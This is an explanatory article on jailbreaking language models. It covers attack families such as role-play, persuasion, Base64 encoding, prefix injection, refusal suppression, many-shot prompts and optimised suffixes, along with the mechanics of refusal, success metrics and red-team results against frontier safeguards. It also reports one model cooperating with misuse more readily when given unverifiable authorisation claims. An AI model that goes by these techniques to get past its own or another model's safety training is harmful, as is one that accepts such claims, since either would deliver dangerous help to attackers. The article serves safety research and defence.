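# Jailbreaks of language models: why they are a central reliability problem, and what is known of how they work

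## What a jailbreak is and how a chat model refuses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers turn one into a chat assistant with a second stage of training, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes as designed to make the outputs helpful, honest and harmless. Part of this stage, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse requests that break the developer's rules, such as requests for help with violence or crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

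*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, and applies a transformation $T$, which may be a rewording, a wrapper or an added string, to get the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model returns a response $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge sees $R$ and $P_{harm}$ but not $P_j$, because the transformation may have disguised the request too well for anyone to match an answer against it. Under this definition, a harmless answer to a different question is not a jailbreak, and neither is an answer to a request that the model would have granted anyway.

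### Neighbouring failures

Models sometimes grant undisguised harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports how often several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave harmful answers with no jailbreak. The rate was between 0 and 0.5% for three Llama-2 chat models from Meta, and between 7 and 9.5% for three Qwen models from Alibaba. An attack that succeeded 10% of the time on those Qwen models would therefore have raised the rate only slightly.

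Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who supplies the hostile text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, who tries to get round the restrictions on its outputs. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, and the user is often the victim. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and lists web pages, files and tool descriptions among the places where instructions can be planted. Prompt injection works because models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A jailbreak doesn't depend on this weakness, because the instruction comes from someone entitled to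 give instructions and the model's mistake is to follow it.

Usage is not settled, though. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 blog note, Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's document treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks in a broader category, direct prompting attacks, but NIST still uses the word "inject" for a jailbreak in one passage. Attackers can also combine jailbreaking with prompt injection. Someone who plants text in a document to draw out harmful content also has to defeat the model's safety training, and Iyer and colleagues note that such attacks typically hide a persuasive or disguised request inside the planted text.

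A person who controls a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether without a clever prompt, by training it further on a modest set of examples. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. Arditi and colleagues use "jailbreak" broadly enough to include changes to the model, calling their own edit of a model's weights a "white-box jailbreak". Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and prefilling (where the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply) because they want to study only failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. This narrower sense suits the study of what causes jailbreaks, because the model fails to refuse even though its refusal machinery is still in place.

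### The main families

The literature is large and has no agreed classification. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026, merged them into 2,521 distinct attacks, and found one well-known method under 29 different names. Of the 430 attack types in their scheme, 316 fall under jailbreaking. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into a different seven. The families below recur in the literature under different names.

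Role-play and persona prompts ask for the answer as part of a fiction, or from a character whose rules differ from the assistant's. Persuasion prompts address the assistant as itself but add a reason, an appeal or a professional setting that makes the request resemble a legitimate task. Other prompts leave the request unchanged but specify the form of the answer, such as its opening, its style or phrases to avoid, to make the usual refusal less likely.

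In encoding and rare-language attacks, the attacker writes the request in a cipher, with substituted symbols, or in a language that was scarce in the safety training, and relies on the model to understand it anyway. In many-example prompts, the attacker puts sample exchanges in which harmful questions receive answers before the request, exploiting the tendency of language models to continue a pattern. Iyer and colleagues classify many-example prompts as exploitation of in-context learning, a category with 8 types in their scheme, compared with 79 for deception and psychological manipulation and 79 for obfuscation.

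To find an optimised suffix, a program tries out strings of tokens at the end of a harmful request and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. The search often uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), and the suffixes it produces usually look like gibberish. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so the threat to closed models depends on whether suffixes found on open models also work on them. NIST treats such transfer as an established route of attack, but Arditi and colleagues call it unclear. Multi-turn approaches spread the request over a conversation that begins with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one.

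*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coarser division, between attacks that search over individual tokens and attacks that work on the meaning of the prompt. The second kind reads as normal language and can be written by a person or another language model. The distinction matters for research on mechanisms because an explanation of why a string of gibberish works may not explain why a plausible cover story does.

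### One request on its way through the model

Suppose someone types a harmful request into a chat window and adds no jailbreak. The software wraps the request in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. It may also add the developer's standing instructions in front, as a system prompt. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one.

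That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the stream $x_i$ of the token at position $i$ changes as follows:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{next} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The first addition comes from attention, the only step that moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights, which sum to one, to the current token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. A head that puts most of its weight on the dangerous word in a request copies information about that word into the current token's stream.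 The second addition comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's stream separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the first output token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process to pick the next one. Refusals tend to open with one of a few stock phrases, such as an apology, and the rest of the reply usually follows from the opening. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), the effects of safety training appear mainly in the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Explaining why a model refused therefore largely means finding what in the residual stream at the final position made an apology likely.

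Most of the experiments measure at one of two places. The first is the last token of the instruction. Since information flows only forward, this is the earliest point at which the stream can hold anything about the whole request. The second is the stretch of template tokens after the instruction, often called post-instruction tokens, and above all the last of them, from which the first output token comes. They look like mere punctuation. Yet when Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left them out and put the same harmful requests to three small open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, refusals fell:

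| Model | Refusal rate with the template tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues infer that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process the template tokens. That is probably too strong, since all three models still refused more than half of the requests without these tokens. A prompt without them is also unusual, which might by itself weaken trained behaviour. But the template tokens clearly contribute to refusal, and a measurement at the last instruction token can miss their effect.

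### Reading and changing activations

An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that at some layer the harmless requests average (1, 2) and the harmful ones average (4, 6). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. This is a direction, a line in activation space along which requests vary from harmless to harmful. We find how far a new activation such as (10, 5) lies along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Cosine similarity divides that score by the length of the activation, here about 11.2, and gives 0.89. It measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths, with 1 for the same way, 0 for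 a right angle and −1 for opposite ways.

A linear probe is a small classifier that draws a straight boundary. In the example, it could label every request that scores above 4.7 as harmful, since 4.7 is the midpoint between the two averages, 2.2 and 7.2. Linear probes often do well on real models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn again in the middle of a reply. At those tokens, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless content well in models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. The reply's own tokens carried much less of the signal.

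Now suppose that the harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. Yet the coordinates still show which requests are harmful, because they have the same sign for harmful requests and opposite signs for harmless ones. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can learn this kind of rule.

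Steering and ablation change an activation while the model runs. Steering adds or subtracts a vector. For example, adding (3, 4) to a harmless request's activation, (1, 2), moves it to (4, 6), the average for harmful requests, and the later layers use the new value. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. The activation (10, 5) had a score of 10 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the experimenter subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). This leaves (4, −3), which scores zero along that direction and is otherwise unchanged. Experimenters can also ablate an attention head by deleting its contribution to the stream.

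Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not start from a property that the experimenter has chosen. It is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a large stock of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

A classifier can read a property from a model's activations even if the model does not use that property. If every jailbreak in a data set were long and every ordinary request short, a classifier could separate them perfectly by length alone. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on compressed activations, layer by layer, and found that jailbreak prompts and benign prompts separated clearly. They do not take this as evidence that a layer causes jailbreak behaviour. Their results support this caution, because they report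 similar patterns across all their models, including base models, which have had no safety training and so have no trained refusals for a jailbreak to get past. In the base models, the classifiers must have detected something other than the defeat of a refusal.

To test whether a property causes an output, researchers have to change the property, hold the rest as constant as possible, and see whether the output changes. The precision of the change also matters. Kadali and Papalexakis went on to skip the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal in a Llama model whose refusals had already been removed. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. But skipping a layer discards everything it computes, so the result does not show that the signal the classifiers found was responsible. Ablating a single direction is far more precise, but it can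 still be unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues, who showed that a single direction controls refusal in their models, concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" and that the name "refusal direction" describes only what it does.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the requested harmful content. The grader is seldom a person, because expert evaluation is slow and expensive and a single study may produce thousands of responses. Early studies searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted a success when they found none. Others reused moderation classifiers, which flag any kind of harmful content. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* why both methods are poor substitutes for expert evaluation. A response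 can avoid every stock phrase and still be useless. It can also be toxic without answering the question, or answer it in neutral language.

Newer graders judge the response against the original request. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, has a classifier trained for this. Other benchmarks use a general language model with either a simple instruction or a detailed scoring scheme. Researchers use human labels mainly to check the automatic graders, which disagree often enough to alter conclusions about an attack. Mu notes that a grader's false positives directly inflate the success rate.

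Studies of model internals often report a simpler measure, the refusal rate. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, and the table above uses that count. Arditi and colleagues also used a phrase list, but they ran a moderation classifier alongside it because an intervention can make a model incoherent, and a phrase list alone would count incoherent text as a non-refusal.

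## Why jailbreaks count as a reliability problem

An attack success rate is an average over attempts. An average is enough to plan for random failures, such as a part that breaks once in a thousand uses, but jailbreaks aren't random. The attacker chooses the request, the wording and the number of tries, and can ignore every refusal and use the one reply that works. Safety therefore depends on how the model behaves on the worst inputs a determined person can find, and that behavior can be bad even if the average is excellent.

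### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

Suppose that a model gives way on 1% of attempts and that the attempts are independent, so that the chance of each one does not depend on how the others went. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 300 in a row fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. With $p$ for the chance per attempt and $n$ for the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

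$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance, which is not many for a program.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from a test with no failures. Suppose they make 2,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass this test with probability 14%, so the result doesn't rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 86%.

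Real attempts are not independent, which can make persistence either more or less useful than the formula implies. Differences between requests make it less useful. In an extreme case, the 1% average could come from a model that always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest. Someone who wants one particular answer then still has a 1% chance after 300 tries, although someone who would accept any harmful answer can try 300 different requests and have the 95% chance that the formula gives. In a milder case, where half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, 300 tries at a randomly chosen request succeed just under half the time.

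An attacker can learn from a refusal by guessing what triggered it and changing that part of the prompt, so later attempts may have a better chance of success. Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak that works. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to comply with most or all requests of some kind, because whoever has it no longer needs to search. Defenders can learn from repeated attempts too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for releasing the company's GPT-6 Astra model, the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. An account that makes many attempts may therefore face stricter refusals over time.

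Many serious harms also need more than one answer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for that release, OpenAI says it is less worried about a single response on biological weapons that slips past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over several steps. How much protection this gives depends on whether the attacker can retry each step. If a project takes ten steps and each request has a 50% chance of success, an attacker with only one try at each step will finish about once in a thousand times. An attacker who can retry failed steps needs only 20 attempts on average. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore protect more than a refusal that the user can try to get around again.

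In an early round of tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tried basic jailbreaks on four language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that between 90 and 100% of cases produced a harmful response once researchers had tried each attack pattern five times. If the five attempts were independent, a 37% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 90%.

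OpenAI now measures the worst case directly. In one of its tests, automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. The attackers get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better on this measure than earlier OpenAI models, even though the attackers differed considerably from those used in its training. The test covers the model alone, without the product's filters.

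### What rests on refusals and filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In those fields, only the safeguards separate the public product from the restricted one. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials on a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous general model.

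The added safeguards are external classifiers, separate from the model's own training to refuse. For cybersecurity, they work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model trained as a classifier. The results of both stages determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead. In one benchmark, where nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on a browser engine, but took 27 turns on average to do so.

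OpenAI relies on a similar arrangement for Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers that monitor its activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs. OpenAI also looks for misuse afterwards and cuts off the accounts responsible. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards still have to deal with the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

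Layers of defense help most when they fail on different inputs. If a model complies with 5% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, then 0.25% get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 5% can when the same disguise fools both. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### How well the safeguards hold

A model can be slightly safer than another on average but much less safe under attack, so a test of average behaviour alone can miss the difference. Anthropic sent Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 single harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% and Opus 4.8 to 97.46%. Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude with its refusals left out. The attacker could use up to 400 turns on a task, break the task into pieces, and rewind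 the conversation whenever the target blocked it. It completed 57% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The two tests cover different topics, and Fable 5's extra classifiers account for much of the second result.

Anthropic also reports what outside testers achieved. It counts prompts, custom software and teams of models as jailbreaks. Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, while others worked mostly on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

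| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked for one task, none universal |
| Private competition, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more on another | One attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks, none universal |
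| UK AISI, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about attacks, then some multi-step work |

The public competition produced two successes in about 100,000 attempts, or 0.002%. Naively applying the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one success within about 35,000 attempts, yet AISI's specialists had a jailbreak within hours. The two results are compatible because the conditions and the measures of success differed. Competitors had to complete a whole task, had no programmatic access for automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a blocked conversation. AISI's first jailbreak worked only on single questions, and after two more days AISI still could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. AISI also warns against using its time to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, since it was adapting its methods to a new setting.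 But the contrast shows that a crowd's success rate is not an upper limit on what specialists can achieve.

The best-defended systems have become harder to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. The UK government's announcement of that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

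Protection against jailbreaks is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said the latest models took from 30 minutes to five hours to break, depending on the provider. Jailbreaks took only about 10 minutes for requests that companies had not invested in guarding against. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's tests and still produce toxic text for a casual user on the day it is released.

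Automation could make jailbreaks easier to find again. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to the safeguards in the table. They got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

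New versions of a model don't improve in every respect either. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and found that it cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Persuasion prompts often include a false claim of authorisation.

A jailbreak can lead to users losing access to a model even when it gives an attacker little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone.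 Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July. Anthropic says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, all users lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks after a minor jailbreak.

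### How much depends on the grader

All the success rates above depend on someone's decision about what counts as a success. Mu compared six automated graders with human labels on the same responses, using one shared language model for the five graders that needed one. The harder of the two data sets holds 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to eight kinds of attack. None is an outright refusal, and human labels mark 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu reports the graders' accuracy and error rates, from which the underlying counts follow for three of them:

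| Grader | Responses counted as successes | Of these, failures according to humans | Successes missed | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict. The three success rates differ by less than three percentage points because false alarms and misses partly cancel. The individual verdicts are much less reliable, and more than a third of the attempts that JailbreakBench counts as successes are failures according to the human labels. Errors in individual verdicts are the more serious problem for research on mechanisms,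 because a study that compares the activations of successful and failed jailbreaks will have many examples in the wrong group.

Grading errors matter more as models get safer. On Mu's other data set, which includes refusals, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes, the lowest rate of any grader. If that rate held for a model that was actually jailbroken in 1% of attempts, the grader would report a rate of between 6 and 7%, and most of the recorded jailbreaks would be grading errors. To address this problem, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a second, independent judgement to check every apparent success in its study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Such a check removes false alarms, but it cannot recover successes that the first grader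 missed.

### The case for asking why jailbreaks work

Developers can repair a jailbreak without knowing why it worked. They collect examples, train the model or a classifier on them, and confirm that the attack now fails. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier tests and also runs new automated attackers against each model, which extends coverage to the attacks they find. Many other attacks probably remain uncovered, since Iyer and colleagues found thousands of distinct ones in the literature.

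An explanation of how jailbreaks work might help researchers predict attacks that nobody has written yet. If they knew which step in the model's computation an attack disturbs, they could expect other inputs that disturb the same step to work too. They could also check whether a patch had repaired that step or had only trained the model to recognise one wording. For example, if many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the training to be helpful and the training to refuse, a filter for one cover story would leave that conflict in place, and other cover stories should still get through.

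A jailbreak is also more urgent if its cause is hard to fix. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Assessors may raise the score if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. To judge this, they need at least a rough idea of why the jailbreak works.

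One objection is that separate classifiers may be enough. A company that uses them to block harmful exchanges doesn't need to know why the model would have complied, and the fall from 57% to 5% in Anthropic's automated test shows how much they can achieve. Training against attacks can also generalise without an explanation of why the attacks work. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, and Astra refused at high rates across the set.

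These results are good evidence that defences can improve without a theory of jailbreaks. But classifiers are models too, and people can jailbreak them. To catch more disguised requests, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A larger margin blocks more legitimate requests, especially from security professionals, whose work looks like an attacker's. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a classifier, which leaves the model's own refusals as the only barrier.

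The two approaches also overlap, because both companies' filters use the model's activations. A probe can work well even if no one can explain why, but without an explanation it is hard to predict which new attacks it will miss. It may have learned a sign of harm that every attack must produce, or one that happened to appear only in the attacks it was trained on.

A second objection is that jailbreaks often produce poor answers. In the GPT-4o mini data that Mu used, 257 of the 330 non-refusals did not count as successful jailbreaks, so a model can stop refusing and still give the attacker nothing useful. Anthropic's scale gives a technique a lower capability score if it yields many outputs, only some of them good, and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. The objection is a sound reason to discount success rates based on missing refusal phrases, but a weaker reason to ignore jailbreaks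 altogether. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and some of the poor answers may reflect its limits. A more capable model could give a better answer after the same failure to refuse.

Information that is available elsewhere also gives the attacker little. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have scored as severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon case looks similar if other models could do the same work. This argument is weaker when a model is more capable than the public alternatives. Opus 4.8, for example, was no substitute for Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. What a frontier model can provide may not be available elsewhere, so its developer needs to know before release whether its refusals will withstand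 jailbreaks.

If a trick gets a model to answer a trivial request it was trained to refuse, researchers can learn something about how refusal fails, even if the answer is harmless. The trick may not work on more dangerous requests, and Anthropic stresses that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Why some stay narrow and others become universal is also a question about how jailbreaks work.

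### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation of jailbreaks should predict which attempts succeed. Testing it requires comparing jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed on the same model, since length alone might distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary requests. The explanation should also predict better than simple guesses, such as those based only on the type of attack. If role-play prompts succeed 40% of the time and ciphers 5%, someone who knows only the type can already predict success better than chance.

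Changing the proposed cause should also change the behaviour. If jailbreaks work by weakening some internal signal, restoring that signal while the jailbreak is still in the prompt should bring the refusal back, and weakening it without a jailbreak should make the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers also have to test the same change on harmless requests, because an intervention that makes the model refuse everything or write nonsense will stop jailbreaks too.

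The hardest requirement is that the explanation hold for attacks it was not built on. Holding out random prompts is too lenient a test, since hundreds of jailbreaks may share one template, leaving near-copies on both sides of the split. A stricter test is to leave out a whole family of attacks, such as all encoding attacks, develop the explanation on the rest, and then try it on the missing family. The choice of family matters because an explanation built on one kind of role-play may work on another kind, since both tell the model a story, and still fail on a string of gibberish.

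An explanation can pass one test and fail another. A probe might predict an attack's success very well by detecting a by-product of the real cause, yet changing that by-product would have no effect on the attack. An intervention might restore refusals against every attack in a study because it makes the model more likely to refuse in general, even if the attacks had worked in quite different ways.

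## How safety training leaves gaps

A chat model goes through several kinds of training with different aims. Pretraining makes it good at continuing text, instruction training makes it do what users ask, and safety training makes it refuse some of what they ask. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in this training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

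Competing objectives arise when a prompt forces a choice between refusing and doing something else that training rewards. In an attack called prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The model tends to comply because the phrase is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals almost never follow such an opening in pretraining text, so the model then tends to answer the request. In another attack, refusal suppression, the user sets style rules that exclude the words refusals usually contain.

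In mismatched generalisation, a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse, because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. The standard example is Base64, which writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions encoded in Base64, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests in that form, so it could answer an encoded request that it refused in English.

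A developer can close a particular mismatch by adding the missing kind of input to the safety data, but the number of possible encodings, languages and formats grows with the model's abilities. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives are harder to remove because the conflict lies in the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on. Its training rewarded good answers, penalised departures from the pretrained model, and included a term for predicting ordinary text. These terms trade off against each other, but a large enough penalty for harmful answers could outweigh the others, at least on prompts that appear in training.

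### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then Anthropic's latest model, on 32 harmful requests. The requests came from the two companies' own adversarial testing, so earlier safety work had targeted these exact requests. Wei and colleagues tried 30 versions of each, including an unmodified control, and labelled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, so stricter graders would probably have reported lower success rates.

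| Change to the request | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
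| The most elaborate combination | 94% | 81% |
| Best of 28 methods for each request | 100% | 100% |

The altered versions of the attacks are the most useful for explaining why the attacks work. Refusal suppression worked on 8 of the 32 requests to GPT-4, while an equally long and odd set of rules with the opposite content worked on none, so the content of the rules made the difference. The evidence on prefix injection is weaker. It worked on 7 requests to GPT-4, while the version with the neutral greeting worked on 2, and it worked on none of the requests to Claude.

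To check that the jailbreak methods were not tuned to the original 32 requests, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer. They did not look at these requests until they had collected the data. The most elaborate combination of methods succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

Targeted training can block one kind of jailbreak, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and a role-play prompt that jailbroke GPT-4 three times in four never worked on Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same prompt, which suggests that it had partly learned to reject the role-play framing itself. Other jailbreak methods still worked on Claude.

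The clearest sign that greater ability can open gaps in safety training came from the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Base64 requests succeeded only 3% of the time, and 91% of the replies were unclear, because the model could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and was therefore vulnerable. By contrast, the popular role-play prompt succeeded 97% of the time on the smaller model. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't by itself stop jailbreaks, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

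These rates come from models of early 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that, without access to the weights or the training data, they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Their explanation is less certain than the fact that the attacks worked, because a hypothesis can help someone design effective attacks and still be wrong about why they work.

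### The first few tokens

Why should a few words at the start of a reply matter so much? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that many attacks succeed because safety training acts mainly on those words, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest once that token is in place:

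$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can reduce the probability of a harmful response to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest of the response, given that first token, can stay as high as it was before safety training, so an attacker who gets the model past the first token meets no further resistance.

Qi and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 as the judge. The chat versions opened with one or two stock phrases in about 96% of their replies. The base versions, which had no safety training, produced harmful output for 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers started the base models' replies with an apology and the beginning of a refusal, those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already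 taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

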